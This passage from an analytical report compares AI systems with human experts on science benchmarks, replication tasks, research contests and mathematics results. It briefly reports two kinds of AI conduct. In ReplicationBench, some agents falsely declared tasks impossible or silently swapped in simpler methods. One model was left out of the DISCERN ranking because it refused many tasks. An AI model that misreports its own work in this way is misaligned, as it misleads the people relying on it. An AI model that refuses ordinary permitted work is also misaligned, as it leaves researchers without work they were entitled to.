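The competition also contained a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark. Epoch AI tried to correct for this by reweighting the scores, which raised the average team's result to about 30% and the combined result of all teams to 52%. But the same correction put o4-mini at about 37%, when its measured score on the full benchmark was 19%. The post expresses doubt about the adjustment, so the estimate of human performance, 30% to 50%, is very rough.

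### The LitQA2 comparison

In an earlier comparison, the experts had much more time. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) tested PaperQA2, an agent that searches for scientific papers, summarises the relevant passages and writes an answer. The agent and the experts answered questions from LitQA2, which has 248 multiple-choice questions about details that appear in the main text of recent biology papers but not in their abstracts. They could also reply that they had insufficient information.

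The baseline came from nine people who had a PhD in biology or a related science, or were studying for one. They had up to a week for each quiz of 20 to 40 questions, and could use the internet and their institutions' journal subscriptions. They earned $3 to $12 per question, depending on performance. They gave 266 answers in total, so most questions had only one human attempt.

The researchers measured accuracy, the share of all questions that a participant answered correctly, and precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct. PaperQA2 had an accuracy of 66.0% and a precision of 85.2%, while the experts averaged 67.7% for accuracy and 73.8% for precision. Out of every 100 questions, PaperQA2 answered about 77 and got 11 wrong, while the experts answered about 92 and got 24 wrong. The difference in precision was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not.

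So PaperQA2 found no more right answers than the experts did, but it made fewer mistakes because it was more willing to decline to answer. This is an advantage in a literature review, where a false statement can do more harm than a gap, but it is a narrower achievement than "superhuman" suggests. In *PaperQA2*, the announcement by FutureHouse, which built the agent, Rodriques (2024) claims "higher accuracy" than biologists with PhDs, although the agent's measured accuracy was slightly lower.

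The agent's advantage in precision is also in some doubt. The team wrote 101 of the questions after most of the engineering, to check whether it had tuned the agent to the earlier ones. Accuracy hardly changed on these, which Skarlinski and colleagues take as reassuring. But precision fell by about ten percentage points for the three versions of the agent in their table, for example from 91.3% to 81.8% with GPT-4-Turbo. The new questions may have been harder, or the tuning may have helped on the old ones. Even the lower figure is above the experts' 73.8%, but the experts' average covers both sets of questions, so the real lead may be smaller than it looks.

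### Tools, cost, leaked questions and wrong answers

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same tools as the system under test. If a machine can search the web and the experts cannot, the test partly measures the value of web access. The experts who answered the LitQA2 questions were not supposed to use AI tools such as ChatGPT, but the researchers had no way to enforce this. Epoch AI allowed its human teams to search the internet and write code, but banned generative AI.

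Barring experts from using AI makes sense when testing what people can do without it, but less sense when testing whether machines can replace scientists, who now have AI tools of their own. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which they would compare with a person driving a car that has modern safety features. Testing experts both with and without AI would answer both questions.

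Cost can also distort a comparison. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and takes 30 minutes to answer a question, while a machine's attempt costs $1. The machine could make 50 attempts for the price of one human answer. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* requires the same price limits for both sides. This rule is fair for deciding whether to employ an expert or a machine, but it may favour a cheap system that could not match the best expert however much was spent on it.

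A model may have memorised the answers if its training data included the test questions. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend questions that the testers have never published. In the LitQA2 study, leaked questions helped the humans instead. Some were on the software site GitHub, and other websites had copied them, so people could find the answers with an ordinary Google search. In a third round of quizzes, several people scored above 90% on question sets where the earlier average was 66.3%. The researchers excluded the affected answers.

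The answer key may also be wrong. A company blog, Digital Applied (2026), reports that an Epoch AI audit in June 2026 found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems. If errors were equally common in the MIT competition, about ten of its 23 problems would have been faulty, whereas the gap between o4-mini and the average team was less than one problem.

Readers can detect such faults only if developers publish the details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology. Under it, developers should state how many people took part in the human test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also describe any differences between the human test and the machine's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports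 say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found that developers had provided many details inconsistently and a few not at all.

### Answering questions and completing research

A question-and-answer test would leave out much of research even if its expert baseline were perfect. The person who writes a test question has already chosen the problem, made sure it has an answer and removed most of the irrelevant information. Scientists have to do this themselves, and often have to work out whether they can trust their data.

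Huang and colleagues built DISCERN to test some of this work, using 203 tasks based on real biological datasets and divided into three levels. On the first level, an agent must decide whether the data are sound. On the second, it must analyse data while avoiding traps. In one task, it looks for regions of the genome where the proteins that DNA winds around carry a chemical mark. The software's default setting searches for narrow regions, but this mark covers broad ones. With that setting, the program runs normally and returns a result that looks complete but understates how much of the genome is marked. On the third level, the agent proposes a hypothesis and defends it through three rounds of criticism.

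The eight models earned perfect scores in 60.8% of evaluations on the first level, 34.2% on the second and 0.6% on the third. Some of this decline comes from the marking scheme, since it is harder to get full marks for a hypothesis than for spotting a corrupt file. The best-ranked model still averaged about 73 out of 100 on the third level. The models were also scored against a marking scheme rather than compared with scientists, and biologists might rarely earn full marks for a hypothesis either. But DISCERN found that agents sometimes recognised a problem in the data and then ignored it in their conclusions, a weakness that a knowledge test would miss.

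Tests of answers are cheap, can cover hundreds of topics, and usually take little judgment to mark. Marking research is much less reliable. In the PaperQA2 study, four experts checked whether the sources cited in encyclopaedia articles supported individual statements. They agreed on only 31 of the 40 statements that more than one of them graded. Experts would probably disagree more often about whether a hypothesis was original or an experiment worth doing.

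### What a convincing test would contain

A test that could support a claim about many fields would combine both kinds of evidence. The testers would need to do the following:

1. List the fields in advance, and state which of the three rules they will use and what share of fields counts as "many".
2. Choose tasks from the whole research loop in each field, including some complete research projects and some problems with no answer.
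3. Recruit enough specialists in each field to estimate the median and the upper percentiles, and give them realistic time and pay.
4. Test these specialists with and without AI, and report the tools, cost and number of attempts on both sides.
5. Keep the tasks secret until the test is over, and ask other experts to check the answer keys.
6. Have independent specialists grade the open-ended work without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it.
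7. Publish the margin and its uncertainty for each field, so that readers can apply a different rule if they prefer.

The main obstacle to comparing a machine with experts in many fields is probably cost. Hiring 30 experts in each of 20 fields for 40 hours at $100 an hour would cost $2.4 million, which might pay for a good set of short tasks. If each expert instead spent 500 hours on a research project, about three months' work, the cost would be $30 million before laboratory expenses. A cheaper option would be to give the machine the questions and data from projects that scientists have finished but not yet published. The scientists' results would then serve as the baseline, although the machine would not have had to choose the questions.

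## Results on exams and research tasks across the sciences

Each test so far covers one kind of work and often only one field. AI systems do best on exam questions with short, known answers. They do less well at analysing data and reproducing published results, and the few attempts at complete research papers have mostly fallen short. Models improve quickly, so a score from 2025 may understate what current systems can do.

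### Exams

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, designed so that a web search will not give the answer. It includes only questions that both specialist reviewers answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. According to CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, specialists score about 65% on questions from their own field, and experts in other fields score 34%. In April 2026, CodeSOTA listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro first with 91.9%. Another leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), reports a specialist score of 69.7% and ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 94.3%.

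The two leaderboards' scores for Claude Opus 4.6 differ by three percentage points, or about six questions. This makes them unreliable for ranking the leading models, but on both, the best model scores more than 20 points higher than specialists in their own fields, so AI is superhuman by that standard on this exam.

Humanity's Last Exam is broader and harder. Its 2,500 questions cover dozens of subjects in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Scale AI, a data company that helped create the exam, says nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and 14% require reading a diagram or figure.

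When the exam came out, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored only 8.3%. By 12 February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The article gives a figure of around 90% for human experts in their own subjects, although a press figure is much weaker evidence than a measured baseline. If that figure is about right, AI was well behind specialists in their own subjects in early 2026, but probably far ahead of any one person on the exam as a whole. For example, someone who scored 90% in one subject and zero in the others would get less than 2% on an exam with 50 equally weighted subjects.

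The exam's creators, quoted by the University of Sydney (2026), say that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest that a system could do research autonomously. In the early tests, most models also gave wrong answers with high confidence, which is a serious fault in research because there is no answer key to check against.

Exams in single fields give mixed results. The best models outperform the average chemist on ChemBench, but Stanford HAI reports that they struggle with some basic tasks. On PHYBench, a set of 500 original physics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.9% in 2025, compared with 61.9% for human experts. Newer models may have overtaken the experts since then. Also in 2025, an AI agent called Physics Supernova scored 23.5 out of 30 on the International Physics Olympiad, which ranked it 14th out of 406. The contestants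 are school students, so this ranking doesn't show how the agent compares with experts.

### Questions that require several papers

Exam questions contain most of the information needed to answer them, but the 784 questions in *PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) require an agent to find that information first. For example, an agent may have to calculate how much one method improves on another whose result is in a different paper. The agent can search the web, read PDFs, extract numbers from charts and run code.

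The best system, a group of agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 38.8% of the questions correctly, and 18.5% of the hard ones. The human baseline, three doctoral candidates with access to Google and GPT-4o, scored 83.5% on 200 of the questions. The gap was especially large on hard questions with open-ended answers, where the candidates scored 82.4% and the agents 13.6%.

Stanford HAI overstates the scope of the PaperArena comparison by describing it as one on "end-to-end scientific research tasks". Every question has a known answer, and all the papers are about AI, so the test covers only one field. Three people are also too few to represent experts in general. But the gap is so large that these limitations probably don't explain it. PaperArena therefore shows that the agents of 2025 were well behind doctoral candidates at combining information from AI papers, though the result is weak evidence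 about the models of late 2026.

AstaBench covers a wider range of work. Its developer, the research institute Ai2 (2026), says it contains thousands of problems in four categories: understanding the literature, writing code, analysing data and carrying out complete discovery projects. When Ai2 first published results in August 2025, its own Asta v0 agent had the highest overall score, about 53%. Performance was uneven across the categories.

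### Repeating published research

Astrophysicists do much of their work on computers, using public data, so an agent can in principle repeat a whole paper. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) divided 20 peer-reviewed astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most written by an author of the original paper. An agent received the data and the text of the paper, with the key results removed, and had up to six hours to write and run its own code. Its numerical answers had to fall within a margin of error that the authors set.

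One of the easiest tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions. One of the hardest requires the agent to write a program that calculates gravitational forces between particles, then measure the program's error. Experts estimated that the tasks would take a person from a few minutes to several weeks.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of 22%. (The paper's abstract and Stanford HAI both put the best models below 20%, but the paper's detailed results show 22%.) It submitted answers to about 88% of the tasks, so roughly three-quarters of its answers were wrong. Its score rose to 39% when the researchers counted only the best of several attempts, so it could do many of the tasks, but not reliably.

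Some agents stopped early and wrongly reported that a task was impossible or needed too much computing power. Others replaced the paper's method with a simpler one or left out a necessary step. Ye and colleagues warn that non-experts may not notice such errors, which limits how much an astronomer could rely on an agent for work outside their own specialism.

ReplicationBench has no measured human baseline. The original researchers had far more than six hours to obtain the published results, and it is unclear how many other astrophysicists could reproduce them under the same conditions. A score of 22% is low for a research assistant, but it does not show how far the agents were behind people.

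Agents did much better in a later test in the social sciences. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced. For the three best agents, more than 85% of the estimated effects had the same sign (positive or negative) as the published ones, and more than 70% fell within the published 95% confidence interval. The second figure is more informative, because random guessing would get the sign right about half the time.

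The two tests are not directly comparable. The best agent in the social science test used GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model in the astrophysics test, and statistical analysis in the social sciences probably follows more standard methods than analysis in astrophysics. But the results contradict Stanford HAI's general claim that frontier models "cannot reproduce published research". The claim was largely true of the astrophysics papers in 2025 but no longer true of the social science papers in April 2026.

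### Analysing data

In Stanford HAI's survey of 2025, AI agents answered 33% of the questions correctly on UnivEarth, a test about Earth observation data, and their code failed to run 58% of the time. In the same survey, the best models scored about 17% on BixBench, which covers bioinformatics (the analysis of biological data by computer). The survey gives no expert baseline for either test.

More recent scores in genomics come from OpenAI's *GeneBench Pro*, a set of 129 problems that each require a multi-step analysis. GPT-5.4 solved 8.9%, GPT-5.5 solved 12.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7%. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved 31.5%. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 16.0%. OpenAI created the test and its models did best on it, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. For this purpose, OpenAI gave 50 unpublished problems to Artificial Analysis, an independent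 benchmarking firm.

Models often noticed a warning sign in the data but went ahead with an unsuitable analysis. They showed the same weakness on DISCERN, the life sciences benchmark described earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall DISCERN score, 78.1 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 75.8 and Claude Opus 5 with 75.6. The much older GPT-4.1 scored 39.8.

Astra led at two of DISCERN's three levels, checking data and proposing hypotheses, while Opus 5 led at the third, analysis. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 earned the only perfect score for a group of tasks, on protein data, but also the lowest score for any group, 3.5. Huang and colleagues found that 46.8% of the 94 hypotheses the models submitted deserved no credit for novelty. They left Claude Fable 5 out of the ranking because it refused so many tasks.

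### Contests with human research teams

Google researchers have compared AI-written software with methods that scientists developed over years. Their system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), works on problems where a computer can score each program's output. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe the procedure:

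1. People supply the problem, the data and a scoring rule. They can also supply research ideas, such as summaries of published methods.
2. A language model writes a program, and the computer runs and scores it.
3. ERA chooses one of the existing programs, and the language model rewrites it to try to improve the score.
4. The new program joins the collection, and steps 3 and 4 repeat, often hundreds of times.

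ERA cannot simply choose the best program every time, because a weaker one might lead to something better. It therefore chooses the program with the highest value of

*r* + (1/*n*) × √*N* / (1 + *v*)

Here *r* is higher for programs that rank higher, *n* is the number of programs so far, *v* is the program's visit count and *N* is the total across all programs. A program's visit count rises whenever ERA develops it or one of its descendants. With 100 programs and 400 visits, a program visited once gets a bonus of 0.10, while one visited 19 times gets only 0.01. ERA therefore returns to rarely visited programs when the ones it has developed most stop improving.

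The researchers tested ERA on problems in six areas: genomics, public health, satellite imagery, neuroscience, time series forecasting and numerical mathematics. The genomics problem used measurements of gene activity in individual cells, taken by several laboratories. The software had to remove differences caused by the laboratories' procedures while preserving the biological ones. ERA produced 87 methods, and 40 of them outperformed every published method on a public leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the best published method.

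That method combined two that scientists had already published, using one to correct the data and then the other to link similar cells from different laboratories. Much of ERA's success came from human ideas. It beat the leaderboard with 35 of the 66 methods that started from its own unguided solution, from published methods, or from combinations of these, but with only one of the 12 based on ideas from Google's AI Co-Scientist.

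The comparison also favoured ERA in one respect, because it could optimise its programs for the leaderboard's measures of success, while the scientists may have designed their methods for other uses. But the Google team used separate data for optimisation and for the final test, so ERA had not simply memorised the leaderboard's data.

The public health problem was to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions. Dozens of expert teams send weekly forecasts to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The forecasts cover 52 states and territories for the current week and the following three, and must include the uncertainty of each prediction. The CDC combines them into a single forecast. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA's average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast (lower is better).

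ERA made its forecasts retrospectively, using data available on 1 May 2025. The human teams had only the incomplete figures available each week, which could have put them at a disadvantage. In a separate test, 14 of ERA's forecasting models outperformed the CDC's combined forecast, but that test used only three starting dates. For a convincing comparison, ERA would need to submit its forecasts alongside the human teams before anyone knew the outcome.

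Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving predictions from scientific discovery, which also requires reasoning about theories and causes. ERA's results therefore show that AI can outperform experts at one important part of research when people have already defined the problem and a computer can measure success. In such cases, it can cut the time needed to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days.

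The DREAM Challenges, a series of open competitions in biomedicine, offer a more direct comparison. Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, gave eight language models four tasks from past challenges. Each model received a description of the data and had to write a program that made predictions from it. Four of the eight produced no working code at all. This table compares the best AI result on each task with the human teams:

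| Task | Best AI | Median team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of pregnancy from blood samples (error in weeks) | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Stage of pregnancy from the placenta (error in weeks) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| Premature birth from vaginal bacteria (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Very premature birth from vaginal bacteria (same scale) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

AI outperformed the best team on the placenta task and was close to the median team on the other three. The median team was only slightly better than chance at predicting premature birth, so coming close to it was no great achievement. The best team did far better than any model at predicting very premature birth.

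The human teams had up to three months. In three of the tasks, they could also submit several attempts and use feedback on their accuracy. For the bacteria tasks, they could use extra information about the patients. The models had one attempt, and those that succeeded took two minutes or less to write the code. Neither side had feedback on the placenta task, which makes the AI win there more impressive. The winning AI program used a simpler statistical method than the best human team did.

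The contest is therefore better evidence of AI's speed than of its limits. Sarwal and colleagues tested models such as o3-mini-high and GPT-4o, which were already dated when the study appeared in February 2026. A fairer contest would give current agents the same three months, or at least the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

### Whole papers

Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, proposes research ideas in machine learning, discards those too close to existing work, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts a paper with references. Yamada, Lange and colleagues report in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) that one of the system's papers passed the first round of peer review.

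The team submitted three papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two did not reach it. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the top-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it before the final decision, as it had planned to do with any AI paper.

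The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. It invited negative results, and the accepted paper reported one. People did not edit the papers, but they selected the most promising outputs at each stage. Sakana's researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The result shows that an AI system can occasionally produce an acceptable workshop paper, which is far from matching expert researchers.

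Yamada and colleagues also built an automated reviewer to judge large numbers of AI papers, and compared its decisions on human papers with the conference's actual decisions. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier study. But it approved 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers approved only 17%. The team's finding that newer models write better papers relies on this lenient reviewer, so it deserves some caution.

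The company Intology has reported a greater success. In 2025, a leading conference on language research accepted a paper produced by Intology's system Zochi for its main proceedings, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that such acceptances are hard to interpret. A developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review also depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

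Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a different approach, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, then asked at least one author of each paper to review the agents' work. The agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data.

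The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and access to powerful processors. They reviewed the literature, fixed technical problems, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to repair one fault in the agent software, extend the original five-day deadline and ask for clearer writing, but did not help with the research itself. In a survey before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors.

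The reviewers nevertheless gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, some similar to the human authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model without success, then concluded that no useful signal existed. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000.

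The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, though this did not help much. The AI reviewers identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. This could have lowered the scores, but it does not explain the unspent budgets, the weak experiments or the excess pages. The small sample is a more serious limitation, because two projects cannot represent AI research, let alone science as a whole. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and found almost all the same problems. They plan to test newer models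 on more papers.

The agents' success at engineering is consistent with ERA's results. When each experiment produces a score, an agent can try many changes and keep whatever works. In open-ended research, it must also decide whether an experiment is worth running, whether a failure is informative and when to start again. On the evidence of these two projects, agents in mid-2026 could run experiments well but made these decisions badly.

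### Where AI exceeds the expert baseline

The table below compares the best AI result with the expert baseline by field and kind of task. "Answering" includes exams and questions about published papers. A dash means none of these tests covered that kind of work in that field. The table leaves out mathematics, where a computer can often check the answers.

| Field | Answering | Analysing | Replicating | Completing research |
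|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, chemistry and physics combined | Exceeded (GPQA Diamond, 2026) | – | – | – |
| Chemistry | Average chemist exceeded (ChemBench, 2025) | – | – | – |
| Physics | Not exceeded (PHYBench, 2025) | – | – | – |
| Biology and genomics | Exceeded for precision but not accuracy (LitQA2, 2024) | Published methods exceeded on one problem (ERA, 2025); no baseline (GeneBench-Pro and DISCERN, 2026) | – | – |
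| Reproductive health | – | Best team exceeded on one task of four (DREAM, 2026) | – | – |
| Epidemiology | – | Exceeded, but only in retrospect (ERA, 2025) | – | – |
| Earth science | – | No baseline (UnivEarth, 2025) | – | – |
| Astrophysics | – | – | No baseline (ReplicationBench, 2025) | – |
| Social science | – | – | No baseline (Kohler and colleagues, 2026) | – |
| AI research | Not exceeded (PaperArena, 2025) | – | – | Conference standard not met (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) |

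## Mathematics and algorithms, where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics is the field where AI has come closest to outperforming experts at real research. Between May and November 2026, AI systems answered or helped to answer hundreds of open questions, including two of the most famous in mathematics. Progress came first in mathematics and parts of computer science because, as DeBardeleben explains, the whole research loop can run on a computer, including the check that decides whether an answer is right, so each result can feed straight into the next attempt.

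Unsolved mathematics problems are also useful to AI companies because, as The Economist points out, they are some of the hardest checkable tasks available for reinforcement learning. But a model that becomes excellent at mathematics this way may not improve at work that has no automatic check.

### Generate, check, keep and vary

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms much as ERA searches for better scientific software. A language model changes a program, a computer scores the new version, and high-scoring programs become the starting points for further changes.

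AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so the textbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which can include the square root of −1. DeBardeleben describes it as the first improvement on Strassen's method for 4 × 4 complex matrices in 56 years.

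Such a procedure is hard to find but easy to check. Each of the 48 multiplications combines a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix with a weighted sum from the second. Weighted sums of these products then give the entries of the answer. A computer can expand these sums to calculate how much each pair of entries contributes to each entry of the answer. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 possible contributions, of which 64 must equal 1 and the rest 0.

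Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for large matrices, because the procedure is used repeatedly and the saving compounds. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices uses it at five levels, which takes 48⁵ (about 255 million) multiplications instead of 49⁵ (about 282 million), a saving of about 10%. A real program may gain less because it also has to do additions and move data around. Finding a procedure with 48 multiplications by search doesn't show that 47 is impossible, which would need a separate proof.

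The degree–diameter problem shows how fast such a field can move. The task is to find the largest network in which every point has at most *d* links and can reach every other point in at most *k* steps. If *d* is 3 and *k* is 2, the largest network has 10 points: a starting point, its three neighbours, and two more neighbours for each of those. For most larger values nobody knows the answer, so researchers keep a table of the largest known network for 126 combinations of *d* and *k*. A computer can check any claimed record by counting links and steps.

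DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements in this table between the start of 2026 and 7 October, affecting 80 of the 126 combinations. So 112 of them beat a record that was itself set in 2026. The surge coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted systems, but DeBardeleben warns that the log for earlier years is incomplete and that the figures do not establish that AI caused the increase. Finding out would require tracing how each record was set.

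### What a proof assistant guarantees

Counting can settle a question about one network, but a theorem usually covers infinitely many cases, so it needs a proof. In Lean, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from basic axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A sound kernel accepts only valid proofs, so a language model can try thousands of bad arguments without any of them being accepted.

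Until recently, translating a long proof into Lean took people years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading an effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with a five-year grant. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalised it in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code. Anthropic says people wrote no mathematics or Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem. Buzzard compiled the code himself, but according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. It matters for practical reasons, because it showed that AI could do the formal checking as well as the search.

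The company Axiom Math has used AI agents to formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta describes this as filling one of the biggest gaps in formalised mathematics. New proofs can build on such a library without starting from the axioms each time.

Lean's guarantee has limits. Its kernel is software and can contain bugs. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean accepting a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and a patch is available. Programmers have implemented the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in every implementation, so checking a proof with more than one greatly reduces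 this risk. An author can also add a false axiom, which makes any statement provable, so reviewers have to check what a proof assumes.

A more common danger is a wrongly stated theorem. Suppose a typing error makes a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem cover only exponents that are both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such number exists, so the statement is trivially true and Lean accepts a one-line proof. The kernel has checked the proof correctly, but the proof doesn't establish Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone who knows the subject has to confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem. Lean also cannot determine whether a result is new, important or understandable to people.

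### From Erdős problems to unit distances

In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that Bloom had missed. This was a useful literature search, but not new mathematics.

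A project called First Proof avoided this ambiguity in February 2026. Mathematicians chose ten research problems they had already solved and kept the answers encrypted until AI developers had submitted theirs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts at all ten. Scientific American reported that some solutions looked credible at first, but experts began to question them almost as soon as the answers were decrypted.

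Three months later, another internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's roughly 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row make *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid makes almost 2*n*. Erdős knew of better arrangements but thought the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that for any fixed δ above zero, it would stay below *n*¹⁺ᵟ once *n* is large enough.

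The model found arrangements that break this limit for some fixed δ. The AI news site TensorFeed reports that Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement is tiny in practice, since *n* to the power 0.014 does not reach 2 until *n* is about 3 × 10²¹. But even a δ this small refutes Erdős's conjecture, which ruled out every fixed δ.

According to TensorFeed, OpenAI says it used a general reasoning model with no special training on the problem and no search tools designed for it. People did the first checks, including Sawin and the Fields medallist Tim Gowers. In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard recalls asking whether the counterexample had been formalised in Lean and being told it had not.

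Gowers called the solution a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of things to come. His colleague Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results, this time with Lean proofs. An early version of GPT-6 Astra had found the results, and people then used the model to help write the manuscripts. OpenAI said that the main result on each problem had not improved for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

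### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the answer is no, because the flow can "blow up", developing a singularity in a finite time.

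OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents. They took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. If all 10,000 ran throughout the search, it took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent.

OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, but the two do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team showed this in October. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the Lean check does not show that the paper's proof is correct.

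Credit for the result is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI accessed their data, used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations. If they were true, the result would still show great skill at completing a proof, but it would be much weaker evidence of an ability to find the idea for one.

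Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result on 20 November. In their 79-page paper, a calm fluid reaches infinite speed without any outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, so outsiders could not fully check it.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 groups of results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published the results it considered significant. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most ambitious claims. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to many hard problems, and a solution to the free group factor problem,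 open since the 1940s. An independent advisory group of mathematicians consulted on the release but did not endorse the results.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. The company also revised 14 others. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up about 2% of the collection, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest.

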